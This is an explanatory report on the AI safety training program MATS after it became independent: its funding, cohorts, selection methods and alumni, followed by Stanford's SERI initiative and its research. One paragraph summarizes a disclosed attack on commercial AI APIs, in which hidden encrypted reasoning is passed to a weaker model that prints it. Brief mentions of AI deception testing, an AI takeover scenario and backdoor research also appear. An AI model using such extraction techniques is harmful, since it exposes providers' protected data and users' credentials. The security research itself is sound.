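MATS Research Inc., like BERI, is a US public charity. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a summary of its 2024 tax filing, gives its address as Berkeley. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page dates BERI's sponsorship to before 2024. It gives no date of incorporation but lists a Form 990-N for 2023, the brief return that very small charities file. The corporation therefore probably existed by the end of that year, with little or no income.

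BERI began sending money to MATS soon afterwards, with $1,000 on 29 January 2024, perhaps to test the transfer, and $499,000 four days later. It sent $500,000 each in May and June, bringing the year's total to $1.5 million. Some of this was probably left over from the $2.64 million that Open Philanthropy had recommended in November. BERI sent another $450,000 in March 2025.

The new arrangement confused outsiders for a while. In early 2024, a donor hoping to give through a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay only charities, asked on Manifund whether MATS was a registered charity. Austin Chen of Manifund was not sure, but offered to receive the money and pass it on. The donor eventually found that they could send the money to BERI with a note mentioning MATS.

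MATS also kept using AI Safety Support. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended $2,381,609 to the Australian charity for the program. According to MATS's call for the winter 2024–25 cohort, AI Safety Support would still pay the stipends. MATS also began taking large grants directly in June 2024.

### Why SERI and MATS parted

None of SERI, CISAC or MATS appear to have published a reason why MATS left BERI or why it stopped using Stanford's name. The October 2023 call and the December retrospective both give the old name without explaining the change.

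MATS probably left BERI because it had become very large for a sponsor with a core staff of two. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.07 million in grants to BERI for MATS in 2023, when BERI's total revenue was $7.27 million. If BERI received all of those grants that year, MATS brought in over 40% of its revenue. An organization of that size can afford its own accountant and has good reasons to want control of its own contracts and employees.

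MATS also wanted more funders so that it could support more speculative research. In a comment on the retrospective, the staff said that their choice of mentors depended partly on their funders' preferences, which they mostly shared. A charity with its own accounts can raise money from new donors more easily than a program inside another charity can.

None of this required MATS to drop the name "SERI", but it did so some months before BERI's first payment to the new charity, probably because little of the connection was left. Zhang had gone, the program was in Berkeley, another charity employed its director, and the faculty directors had no visible part in it. Incorporation may have been the deciding factor, because Stanford, like most universities, restricts how outside organizations use its name. A new corporation would have needed permission to keep presenting itself as a Stanford initiative,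 and by 2023 MATS was well enough known in its field not to need the Stanford name.

Someone at Stanford may also have wanted more distance. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 gave universities reason to be careful about projects close to effective altruism, and Edwards, one of SERI's two directors, did not believe in the AI takeover that many MATS scholars were trying to prevent. But MATS was still using SERI's name five months after FTX failed, and Edwards's doubts predated the program. There is no public sign of a quarrel. MATS mentioned its old name in the next call for applications, and Kidd listed SERI in an official biography.

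## MATS as an independent organization, 2024–2026

MATS grew quickly after it became an independent charity. A little over 200 people had taken part by spring 2024, and the total reached 631 in August 2026. Kidd and Smith still lead the organization, as chief executive and chief operating officer. Its staff page lists more than 45 people, compared with eight full-time staff in early 2024.

Kidd also confirmed the likeliest reason for leaving BERI in January 2026, when he said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that he and Smith formed the charity because "we got too big for our fiscal sponsor". The interview was friendly; MATS sponsors the podcast, and its host, Nathan Labenz, has donated to MATS.

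### The program in late 2026

The latest cohort finished on 4 December 2026, after ten weeks in Berkeley and London. It was the first autumn cohort, because MATS now runs three programs a year instead of two. MATS provided scholars, whom it now calls fellows, with a mentor, a research manager, housing, meals and travel. According to its call for applications, they also received a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. At the weekly rate of $1,250 on the program's website, the ten-week stipend was $12,500, only $500 more than scholars received in winter 2023–24.

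The next cohort will run for twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027. MATS is raising the stipend for this cohort to $6,400 a month and the computing allowance on technical tracks to as much as $16,000 a month. In January 2026, when the allowance was $12,000 for the whole program, Kidd said that most scholars used nowhere near the full amount. MATS doesn't explain why it is raising the allowance, but AI agents that write code and run experiments can use up a computing budget quickly.

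After the main program, scholars can apply to continue for six to twelve months at $7,680 a month. MATS accepts more than 80% of applicants. Kidd said in January that about 75% of all scholars continued, which means most now spend nine months or more in MATS. In winter 2023–24, 50 of the 63 scholars applied and MATS accepted 36, or 57% of the cohort.

Foreign scholars can now get help with a J-1 visa, whereas in 2023 MATS told them to come on business visas. In London, MATS works through a British company that it controls. Kidd said on Into AI Safety in early 2026 that MATS had added Washington as a third location. The Washington site is probably small, since the calls for the autumn and winter cohorts list only Berkeley and London.

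Applicants choose among seven tracks. The empirical track covers experiments on AI models, and the theory track covers the mathematics and philosophy of how AI systems reason and act. Three others cover policy and governance, forecasts of how AI will develop, and the security of the computers it runs on. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track on biological risks in a world with advanced AI and another for people who want to start organizations. With the biological track, MATS covers two of SERI's four original threats, though it covers biological risk only in connection with AI.

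MATS research has moved far from the essays of the pilot. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a paper featured on the MATS website by scholars Alexander Panfilov and Joachim Schaeffer and six co-authors, examines how AI companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. The companies encrypt the reasoning and send it to the user's computer, which returns it with the next request. But other models from the same company also accept the encrypted reasoning. The researchers gave it to a weaker, less protected model and got that model to print the reasoning as plain text.

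The method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People often publish logs of their sessions without knowing what the encrypted blocks contain. The team recovered 182 passwords or other credentials from 315,320 such blocks. They told the companies before publishing and proposed fixes.

### Size and staff

MATS has not published a single list of cohort sizes, but most of them follow from its running totals.

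| Cohort | Scholars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | MATS's count |
| Summer 2024, winter 2024–25 and summer 2025 | About 230 together | Rise in the total to 446 |
| Winter 2026 | About 81 | Rise in the total to 527 |
| Summer 2026 | About 104 | Rise in the total to 631 |

These are estimates, because someone who took part twice probably counts once in the total. This may be why MATS elsewhere gives about 120 for summer 2026. MATS planned for 80 scholars in one cohort, apparently winter 2024–25.

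Applications rose from 429 for winter 2023–24 to about 2,200 for summer 2026, outpacing the number of places, so the acceptance rate fell from 15% to about 5%. Kidd thinks applications are rising by 40% to 70% a year, while the AI safety field grows by perhaps 25%. If both trends continue, it will become harder to get into MATS and harder for those who are turned down to find a job.

Much of the growth in staff has been in research managers, who now number at least 25. They include a former US diplomat and a former data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. MATS tried out the role in autumn 2023 with the scholars mentored by Ethan Perez of Anthropic. A research manager met each of them every week and sent Perez a report on their progress and problems, whereas the earlier Scholar Support staff had waited for scholars to ask for help.

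After the following winter's program, the median scholar estimated that research management had given them ten more productive hours over ten weeks, and would have accepted $1,000 instead. The medians for mentors were four hours and $3,000. There is one manager for every four or five new scholars, so the service must cost a good deal, and the scholars' valuations make it hard to justify. The case for it depends more on the mentors, whose time is scarcer, and on problems that a manager notices before a scholar would have mentioned them.

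### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS can't measure which research will make AI safer, so it leaves the choice to people it thinks can judge. In what Kidd calls a "chain of trust", advisers rate the mentors, mentors help choose the scholars, and staff make adjustments at each step.

For summer 2026, 275 people applied to be mentors, and about 30 advisers rated them. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected roughly the bottom 40% on those ratings alone. Kidd said that MATS turned down about 80% overall and that about half of the successful applicants came from the middle group, so staff must have chosen about 27 mentors from the roughly 137 candidates in that group. For candidates who had mentored before, staff looked at ratings from their scholars and from MATS staff. They also listed research agendas they thought deserved a boost, picked people to cover them, and filled the remaining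 places on merit.

The advisers thus decide half of the applications, but the staff choose about half of the mentors, which gives unusual ideas a second chance. Kidd wants perhaps 20 long shots in the portfolio at any time. When MATS chose mentors for neglected areas in an earlier round, it gave extra weight to advisers who specialized in those areas. It also accepted one very prominent researcher who applied after the list was supposed to be final.

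Kidd modeled the committee on expert forecasters, who sometimes predict better than a crowd does. The comparison is imperfect because forecasters earn their reputations from predictions that can be checked against events, while nobody can yet measure whether an AI safety researcher's agenda prevented a catastrophe. These researchers' standing comes largely from the respect of their peers in a small field. The committee will probably be good at spotting careful work but less good at noticing when an approach its members all favor is mistaken.

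At first MATS kept the advisers' names private so they could rate colleagues honestly, and compared this to anonymous peer review. One reader replied that anonymous review is a fairly recent invention without a great record. MATS later named some of the advisers for the winter 2024–25 and summer 2025 cohorts.

The committee's ratings have kept governance research a small part of the program. In January 2026 it made up about 10%, much as it had for two years, compared with 27% for evaluations of AI systems and 26% for interpretability. Kidd said governance researchers had received relatively low ratings, although the committee included many people from that field. He thought governance research might be harder to do well because it is less clear what to do next. He also noted that other fellowships specialize in it and that Berkeley is mainly a center for technical work.

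These reasons are plausible but support different conclusions. If good governance projects are rare, MATS should keep the share low. If governance researchers go elsewhere because MATS is known for technical work in Berkeley, the low share partly perpetuates itself. In 2024 the staff suspected something like the second explanation. They had approached 25 researchers in AI governance and policy, seven of whom were interested, and they thought others might not want to be associated with the Berkeley scene.

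Kidd estimated that 100 to 150 of the mentor applicants MATS rejected were good enough to mentor, and for two or three years he has shared the names of such people with other training programs.

### How MATS chooses scholars

Through summer 2025, each mentor or group of mentors reviewed its own applicants. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the program added some central review for winter 2026 and made the whole review central for summer 2026. A large language model now screens out applicants who clearly fall short and suggests suitable mentors for the rest. A language model also scores the remaining applicants' materials against set criteria. The next steps vary by mentor and can include references, coding tests, sample tasks and interviews.

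A central review saves mentors time and treats applicants more consistently, but one mistake can exclude an applicant from consideration by every mentor. Mentors often disagree about the same person. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant for summer 2024 reports interviewing with twelve of the 40 mentors and receiving offers from five. Most of the interviewers did not make an offer, even though this applicant was unusually successful. When mentors read applications separately, someone most of them overlook can still get in.

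MATS has examined whether the new process chooses better people, but its staff acknowledge that this is hard to tell. They can't observe quality directly. They have mentors' evaluations, reviewers' scores and later publications, but they collected these differently across cohorts.

According to Kidd, the process strongly favors people who have already produced something. He said scholars with research experience do much better on average, and advised applicants to finish a project they could show. Formal qualifications matter less. About 20% of scholars have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% already have a PhD. The median age is 27.

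### What became of the scholars

MATS's figures for its alumni changed during 2026, and so did the group they describe.

| Date | Participants | Share working in AI safety or security | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around January | 446 | About 80% of alumni | Over 150 | Over 7,400 |
| Spring | 527 | 80% of those who finished before 2025 | Over 200 | Over 12,300 |
| August | 631 | 75% of those who finished before 2026 | Over 215 | Over 17,000 |

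The 80% figure probably comes from a MATS survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025. The calls for applications do not give a response rate, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. In January Kidd applied the figure to all 446 participants, some of whom had only just finished the main program, though the spring wording is more careful.

The August figure of 75% also includes everyone who finished in 2025, so the drop does not mean that earlier alumni left. If the older group stayed at 80%, roughly two thirds of the 2025 graduates were working in safety or security. Some of the others may have returned to a degree or still been looking for a job. The job market may also have become harder, and the next survey should help show whether it has.

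Kidd said that the 80% working in AI safety included independent researchers living on grants as well as people with ordinary jobs. The employers that MATS lists include AI companies, government institutes, nonprofits, universities and Coefficient Giving, the program's main funder. MATS does not say how many alumni work for each.

The citation count more than doubled in about eight months, while the number of papers rose by less than half. Interest in the subject is growing and older papers are still being cited, but some of the increase may come from papers that MATS had not counted before. Kidd treats citations as a rough measure of academic influence. He has considered asking advisers to compare papers in pairs and using the results to rank them, as in chess ratings, but MATS has not built a proper system for this.

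These numbers don't measure what scholars would have done without MATS, and the way MATS selects people makes this harder to work out. Kidd told Into AI Safety, "We're not picking the people that we can have the largest delta for," meaning those whom the program would change most. MATS instead looks for people who can soonest lead research and supervise others. That may well be the right policy if good supervisors are scarce. But people chosen this way are the ones most likely to have succeeded anyway, so a high success rate is weak evidence of the program's effect. Kidd acknowledged in the same interview that it is still hard to tell what would have happened otherwise.

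Mentors' predictions have the same limitation, because the mentors were judging ability, much of which scholars already had when they arrived. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS reported that mentors thought that within a year 77% of scholars could publish at a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team, and 16% could found a safety organization.

Alumni figures don't account for the research time that mentors lose by supervising scholars. That winter, 95% of mentors said that supervising one more scholar would take time from their own projects. If they are among the best researchers in the field, as MATS intends, the lost work could be valuable. The benefits to mentors included new collaborators and practice at supervising, and on average they thought they had become 18% better at it. But fewer than expected said that the program had advanced their research agenda.

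MATS could now compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, as SERI could have done with its first applicants. The central review gives many applicants a score, and the cohorts are much larger than SERI's first summer program. Some rejected applicants would go to other programs, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds beyond the alternatives, which is what a donor needs to know.

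### Apollo Research and other new organizations

About 10% of alumni have co-founded safety startups that are still active, according to MATS, and alumni have started more than 30 initiatives in all. Besides Apollo Research and Timaeus, MATS names Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. Thomas Larsen, a scholar in two early cohorts, founded the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for safety legislation.

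Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception, is the best example of something MATS may have caused. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, was a scholar under Evan Hubinger in winter 2022–23. He had already done a PhD in machine learning and worked on alignment independently, but he says on MATS's website that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

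He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people who want to work on the same problem and are also enjoyable to work with. At MATS, he and the others could watch each other's research develop for months before committing to anything, and so learn much more about each other than they could at a careers fair or conference.

MATS chose this testimonial for its own website, and Hobbhahn can't know what he would have done without the program. His account is still more convincing than general praise because it identifies what the program supplied. It also fits with Kidd's view that Hobbhahn is one of a few exceptional people for whom MATS's main job "is just to get out of their way". Hobbhahn would probably have been a good researcher anyway, but he might have lacked his co-founders.

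Hobbhahn later became a mentor, and one of his scholars from summer 2025 is now a research manager at MATS in London. The pilot's organizers had hoped for this kind of self-sustaining community.

### Does MATS mainly supply the AI companies?

Before a careers fair in early 2024, MATS asked scholars which organizations they wanted to meet. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the most popular choices among the 23 who answered. A reader of that winter's retrospective who worked in AI policy thought that most scholars could do more good at government institutes, independent evaluators or new organizations, because the big companies can easily attract and pay technical staff and one more applicant makes little difference to them.

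The reader also argued that MATS could not treat the scholars' preferences as a given, because it had chosen both the scholars and their mentors. If many mentors work at AI companies, their scholars will learn the kind of research those companies do. The reader proposed adding many more mentors in governance.

Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who works at Google DeepMind, disagreed, though he admitted he was obviously biased. He argued that whoever builds very powerful AI should have an excellent alignment team, and that some research needs direct access to the newest models. He also thought beginners could learn better on a company team than at a new organization, which would probably fail. He agreed that it would be bad if alumni went to work on making AI more capable. In MATS's surveys at the time, 3.7% of alumni said they were doing so.

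The staff added that mentors had rated the median scholar's commitment to reducing AI risk at 8 out of 10. Another reader was not much reassured, since many of those mentors had chosen to work at AI companies. The staff then found that mentors at the companies had given their scholars an average of 7.3, compared with 8.0 from other mentors. The staff thought this was probably both because the company mentors were stricter and because they had attracted less committed scholars, while the reader thought the second explanation much more likely. The averages can't show which explanation is right, because the two groups of mentors rated different scholars.

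In 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that much interpretability research does not need the newest models, because freely available ones are now good enough. This weakens one of Nanda's reasons for joining a company, at least for the 44% of scholars who worked on interpretability in winter 2023–24. That reason applies more to research on how to supervise and control AI systems, which Kidd thought had a stronger need for the most advanced models.

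Kidd also said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers like those rated highly. Researchers developed the method for safety, and it helped make chatbots useful and profitable. He was undecided about whether it had done more good than harm. On this view, the small share of alumni in capabilities jobs doesn't show how much MATS has contributed to capabilities, because alumni in safety jobs also help their employers sell better products.

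Kidd's defense is that commercial pressure will lead someone to build artificial general intelligence in any case, so it is better if safe methods exist and cost little to use. He called the current race between the companies "very reckless" and thought governments would have to slow it down. Someone who believes governments could stop the race altogether has less reason to accept this defense.

Salaries probably influence where scholars work too. Kidd estimated that a junior engineer at a leading AI company could earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $170,000 for a research scientist at FAR AI, a safety nonprofit. Some nonprofits, such as the evaluator METR, pay more. MATS's new track for founders may lead more people to work elsewhere. Without a count of alumni by employer, nobody outside MATS can say whether the companies hire a fifth of them or half.

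### Dependence on one funder

MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists $20,891,404 in cash gifts for 2025, more than three times the $6.25 million of the year before. Coefficient Giving gave $15,453,260 and Good Ventures gave $4,558,450. The two are effectively one source, since Good Ventures funds most of what Coefficient Giving recommends, and together they gave $20,011,710, or 96% of the total. If the $450,000 that BERI passed on that year was also their money, their share was 98%.

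Coefficient Giving supplied about 92% of MATS's funding in 2024, counting that year's grant to AI Safety Support and $1.5 million from BERI that was probably mostly Coefficient Giving's money. The 2024 list shows only about 65% coming directly from Coefficient Giving because it omits the grant and lists the BERI money separately. After becoming independent, MATS controlled its own accounts but still had no second large donor.

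AI companies have given only computing credits and access to their models. The largest such gift on the list, worth an estimated $120,000, came from OpenAI in March 2026. These gifts are too small to give the companies much financial influence over MATS.

Coefficient Giving has long influenced MATS, though less directly than its share of the money suggests. Kidd said on Into AI Safety that from the beginning he had tried to understand how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions and "replicate them ourselves". He built the committee of advisers from experts the funder consulted or would have consulted. The funder liked the system and gave MATS more money.

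Haimes, the podcast's host, said this sounded like a warning sign that MATS chose mentors to please its funder. Kidd rejected that, saying MATS had chosen mentors for at least two and a half years without consulting Coefficient Giving, which trusted the process, whatever grant managers had discussed with MATS in its early years. Other funders had been more selective about the research they would support, because they looked for gaps Coefficient Giving had left.

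Kidd's answer addresses interference, and there is no sign that Coefficient Giving vetoes mentors, but it does not address the risk that the two organizations make the same mistakes. If both rely on the same experts, an idea those experts underrate will struggle to get a grant from Coefficient Giving or a place at MATS. Each organization's approval of the other's choices is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kidd has suggested using Coefficient Giving's grants as a partly independent check on which alumni organizations are doing well, but Coefficient Giving also funds MATS, helped to shape its judgment, and supports some of the independent researchers whom MATS counts among its successes.

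In 2023 the staff hoped that having more donors would let them support more speculative research. That might not happen if other donors are pickier, as Kidd now says, but having more donors would still protect MATS if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities. Apart from BERI's transfer, the largest cash gift in 2025 from a donor other than Coefficient Giving was $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, enough to pay the stipends of about 15 scholars in the winter 2027 cohort.

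## What the initiative has done at Stanford since 2022

SERI continued at Stanford after MATS moved to Berkeley. It held academic conferences in 2023 and 2024 and one-day symposia in 2025 and 2026, studied how several disasters might make each other worse, and kept paying students to do summer research. Luby and Edwards still direct SERI and teach the course on human extinction that led to it.

### Conferences on how risks interact

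The April 2023 conference had room for about 80 people on campus, and others could join online. It focused mainly on how one risk can increase or reduce another. In the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's call for papers, *Third Annual Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023*, the organizers noted that AI methods had already produced recipes for thousands of toxins similar to chemical weapons, and asked whether armies or terrorists might use such tools to make deadly pathogens. They told potential attendees not to expect long sessions on AI or any other single threat.

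Florian Jehn of ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, showed how measures against one risk can worsen another. Using less fertilizer protects ecosystems by putting less nitrogen into the environment. But the nitrogen left by heavier use could help the survivors of a nuclear war grow food when they could no longer get fertilizer. Limiting climate change could also make a nuclear winter colder. These effects are a weak reason to pollute, since a nuclear war may never happen, but someone who studied only climate change or only nuclear war could easily miss them.

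The organizers also invited criticism of the field's assumptions, including longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now. Dan Zimmer, a SERI researcher who helped edit the proceedings, explained in CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* that they did so because critics thought the field's philosophical basis was still too narrow. Concern about AI as an existential risk had first become prominent in the 1990s among futurists and transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Zimmer warned against leaving decisions about who must make sacrifices for humanity's survival to a "small, homogenous group of self-appointed specialists". In 2021, by contrast, SERI's student organizers had offered people at their conference free copies of *The Precipice*, by the leading longtermist Toby Ord.

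In 2025, SERI switched to one-day symposia with speakers mainly from the Bay Area. According to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2025* (2025), the first was about risks that arise when global problems interact with the policies meant to solve them. The second was about emerging technologies. Students presented posters at the second, and an EA Forum post, *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium* (2026), advertised the chance to see student research for the first time.

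### A model of several disasters at once

SERI's largest research project in this period was its study of "cascading" risks, connected disasters that add to each other's damage. SERI's *Stanford Cascading Risk Study* lists Luby as the principal investigator and Trond Arne Undheim, a SERI research fellow, as the person who ran the project day to day. Undheim wrote five stories about how humanity might be dying out by 2075, made videos of them, and used them in a survey, discussion groups and a board game.

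The most ambitious result is a model that Undheim published in March 2024 with Taimur Ahmad, also of SERI. Undheim and Ahmad, in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio*, asked how many serious disasters would have to happen close together to put humanity on a path to extinction. They started with the five stories:

- a long boom that ends in a global economic collapse
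- a climate catastrophe in which drought destroys half of the world's food production
- AI systems that take over with the help of human elites
- synthetic biological material that escapes from two laboratories
- a world war that leads to a nuclear winter

They then chose 19 indicators, such as GDP, trade, armed conflicts and atmospheric carbon dioxide, and extended their past trends to 2075. The only health indicator was the adult obesity rate. For each story, they decided when the main events would happen and how much these would change each indicator's growth rate, with 50% for a large effect and 30% for a medium one. A single disaster usually slowed growth rather than causing a decline.

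When they combined disasters, they made growth negative and allowed very little recovery before 2075. They tried three combinations, such as runaway AI with the laboratory leaks. They then tried a "monster" scenario in which everything went wrong, and increased its damage by up to another 30%.

World GDP grows by 3.5% a year in the data. If a disaster halves that rate to 1.75%, the economy is still about 54% larger after 25 years. If the economy shrinks by 1.75% a year instead, it is about 36% smaller.

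Undheim and Ahmad found that the world would recover from any one of the disasters, generally within 25 years. If several struck around mid-century, there would be little or no recovery by 2075. They concluded that two or more disasters would put humanity on a path toward extinction.

That number depends heavily on how the disasters affect each other. When the researchers assumed that two disasters did twice the damage of one, the severe effects began only after five to seven of them. In their summary, they give three to five for a "modest interaction effect". The lack of recovery is also largely due to their choice to make growth negative and limit the rebound. The model therefore shows what could happen if disasters greatly worsened one another, but is not evidence that they would.

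Some of the single-disaster results are hard to believe too. In the world war scenario, GDP is 80% below its 2025 level in 2070 and roughly back to its 2025 level by 2075. If that means the economy shrinks to a fifth of its 2025 size, it would then have to grow by about 38% a year for five years, during what the researchers describe as a collapse of government and severe stagflation.

Undheim and Ahmad acknowledged many of the model's limits. It measures damage only through economic growth, leaves out deaths, and does not reach extinction even in the monster scenario. They recommended building models with far more indicators and taking steps that would protect against several risks at once.

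The focus on economic growth is a particular problem for AI. In the runaway AI scenario, GDP rises quickly even though a class of AI-human cyborgs governs the world by 2070, so people could lose control of their future during an economic boom. Many MATS scholars are trying to prevent that loss of control, so the model is of little use for judging whether their work matters more or less than work on other risks.

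### The summer fellowship in 2026

SERI's 2021 summer program was online and open to people anywhere in the world, and about 70 took part. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship* shows that the program was limited to Stanford students by 2025. The 2026 fellowship was also only for Stanford students, who had to work full time on campus. SERI may have made the change partly because people elsewhere could by then apply to MATS and several similar programs. Office space and money may also have been reasons.

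The 2026 program ran for ten weeks and gave fellows a place to work in Encina Hall, the building that houses CISAC. Each fellow met weekly with a mentor, who could be a professor, a postdoctoral researcher or an expert from industry. Fellows also attended weekly seminars and finished with a poster and a presentation. They could do technical, philosophical or policy projects on any of SERI's four risks.

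The stipend was $8,000, which was $500 more than in 2020 but worth less after inflation. It came to $800 a week, compared with the $1,250 that MATS paid in autumn 2026 on top of housing and meals. But MATS scholars are mostly older and more experienced, while SERI accepts first-year undergraduates.

The CISAC listing for the fellowship showed 164 active applications after the deadline, but not the number of places. If there were 10 to 20 places, as SERI planned in 2020, 6% to 12% of applicants got in, which would make the fellowship almost as selective as MATS.

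### How much of SERI's work is about AI

SERI has never published a breakdown of its work by risk, but the titles of its projects, papers and sessions give a rough idea.

| Period | Items counted | About AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | Featured fellowship projects | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| April 2023 | Papers in the conference proceedings | 2 of 19 | 11% |
| 2024–2025 | Publications selected by Luby's lab | 6 of 14 | 43% |
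| April 2026 | Symposium sessions | 2 of 8 | 25% |

The 2021 figure could be as high as four, because some projects were only partly about AI. For 2023, the contents page of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* lists one paper on the psychological effects of AI and one on its fairness. Two more papers deal partly with AI, one on technologies with both civilian and military uses and one on Undheim's scenarios, and counting these two would raise the share to 21%.

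The agenda in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026) has eight sessions, not counting the opening and closing remarks. One was on AI and geopolitics and another was on AI's effects on society. Together they took up 90 of the 315 minutes, slightly more than the two sessions on biodefense. The AI researcher Stuart Russell also gave the first talk, on emerging technology and existential risks, which could be counted as a third AI session.

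AI's share of SERI's main event therefore probably rose between 2023 and 2026, although submitted papers are not quite comparable with sessions that organizers plan. It is harder to tell whether the fellowship changed in the same way, because SERI's website features projects only from 2020 and 2021.

The publications in Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* have the highest share, but they are a selection, and some of the others, such as a study of teenagers and flooding in Bangladesh, have little to do with SERI. All six on AI are from 2024 and include work on hidden "backdoors" in language models, on whether such models would escalate military crises, and on AI combined with synthetic biology. The lab's description of SERI lists nuclear war, pandemics, biotechnology and climate change but not AI. The omission is probably a mistake, because the list also includes "catastrophic accidents/misuse"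 without saying of what.

Most of this work is about how governments, armies and societies will use AI. The backdoor paper is closest to the technical research that most MATS scholars do.

### What the directors, students and funder thought about AI

Neither Luby nor Edwards seems to have said publicly how SERI should divide its effort among the risks, but in 2023 Edwards himself ranked climate change above AI. At the conference that April, he argued that current institutions would probably fail to prevent catastrophic climate change. He brought up AI as something already helping to spread climate denial.

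Luby said less about the ranking. When he described the conference's AI discussion for CISAC, he mentioned people who might lose their jobs, systems that manipulate behavior, and technologies that might become more engaging than real life. These concerns match the emphasis of his later AI lectures. But he was summarizing other people's work, and SERI's invitation to Russell in 2026 suggests that the directors still took the more extreme risks seriously.

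*Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023) reports that the 145 experts surveyed were especially concerned about AI, biotechnology and the combination of the two. They did not think extinction was a realistic concern for 2075, but were strongly concerned about it for 2225 and later. "Experts" is a loose term here, because SERI had also invited activists, students and people likely to be affected by the risks. Respondents also chose to take part, and people who worry about the future were probably more likely to do so.

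Climate change was the most popular subject among Stanford's students in 2020, but it is difficult to say whether it remained so. There is better evidence that effective altruists elsewhere lost interest in SERI. On the EA Forum, readers' votes gave the announcement of the 2021 summer program 68 points and that of the 2023 conference 29. The post about the 2026 symposium had three points and no comments. By then, people on the forum who wanted to work on AI had many other programs to choose from.

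Open Philanthropy seems to have seen more promise in specialized AI work, since its early grants for MATS were roughly three times what it had given SERI for all risks together. The comparison is only a rough guide to its priorities because MATS also had to house its scholars and pay them more.

### Staff and money

In 2026, the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page listed Luby and Edwards as co-directors of SERI and as affiliated faculty of the center. Both also have other jobs at the university.

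Much of SERI's research after 2022 came from people below the directors, including Undheim, Zimmer and Max Lamparth, who co-wrote the backdoor paper. Stanford Brainstorm's *People*, the staff page of a Stanford mental health laboratory, describes Lamparth as a postdoctoral fellow at SERI, CISAC and the Center for AI Safety. Founders Pledge had listed a postdoctoral fellow first among SERI's uses for more money, and sharing one with two other centers presumably cost less than employing one alone. It is unclear which of the three researchers still work for SERI. Its website also has pages for Emma Beharry and Doug Rosales, without their job titles.

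Open Philanthropy's $1.5 million grant should have lasted until about January 2023, and it is unclear whether it was renewed. In the paper they submitted in October 2023, Undheim and Ahmad thanked Open Philanthropy for a grant but did not say which one. SERI may have received new money or still been spending the $1.5 million.

It is also unclear who pays for SERI now. Stipends for 10 to 20 fellows would have cost $80,000 to $160,000 in 2026. CISAC advertises the fellowship as one of its own opportunities, so the money may come through the center, either from its own budget or from an outside donor.

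## Stanford's hold on AI safety research compared with Berkeley's

MATS began at Stanford and was working from Berkeley within a year. One explanation is that Stanford had little to keep it there. The claim that Stanford generally retains AI safety work less well than Berkeley goes further than that explanation.

A university could gain a hold on a program like MATS through computer science professors who lead safety research groups, doctoral students who stay for years and can supervise newcomers, long-term funding, office space, and legal control. SERI offered MATS almost none of these. Its directors worked outside computer science, and BERI received most of MATS's early funding and later employed the MATS director. But SERI was only a small part of Stanford, and "Berkeley" can mean either the university or the independent organizations in the city.

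### AI safety at Stanford outside SERI

Stanford's School of Engineering has a Center for AI Safety, separate from the nonprofit of the same name that Zhang co-founded. The Stanford center's *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective corporate members, lists three co-directors, 16 affiliated faculty and more than 30 graduate students. One co-director, Clark Barrett, is a computer scientist, as are seven of the 16 affiliates. The center already existed when MATS moved. Mukobi wrote in *The Tree of Life*, a plan for a new student group, that the center was the first Google result for "AI safety" in mid-2022.

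The center has mostly worked on safety problems other than alignment, with much of its research on machines such as aircraft, self-driving cars and surgical robots. Some of its researchers try to prove mathematically that a neural network will behave correctly for every input in some range, instead of only testing it on examples. This works best when engineers can state exactly what correct behavior is, for example that two aircraft stay a certain distance apart. Alignment researchers worry more about systems for which nobody can write such a rule, or which might pursue a goal their designers did not intend.

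The students' interests differ in the same way. The Stanford Center for AI Safety lists 39 graduate students on its website, 33 of them doctoral students. Only two list AI alignment as their subject, one of them a master's student, while four work on lunar navigation. These one-line descriptions are a rough guide, since a few other students study the safety of language models, and some Stanford students probably do alignment research without joining the center. Still, few people there could have mentored a MATS scholar in 2022.

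This has started to change. The safety of large AI models, including alignment, is now one of the center's five research areas. Max Lamparth, who has also been a postdoctoral fellow at SERI, teaches an introductory course on AI safety in the computer science department. Early on, SERI had told Founders Pledge that it was interested in supporting courses on unaligned AI and hoped to give more seed grants to doctoral students and faculty.

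The center also has corporate members, which pay $50,000 to $300,000 a year. At current prices, the three it lists would bring in between $150,000 and $900,000 a year. Its other sponsors include the National Science Foundation, the US military's research agency DARPA, and Open Philanthropy. The center asks companies for a three-year commitment, though they renew each year, and its brochure promises the highest-paying members "direct influence on research direction". One member, Torc Robotics, makes self-driving trucks, so it has more reason to pay for research on vehicles than for alignment theory.

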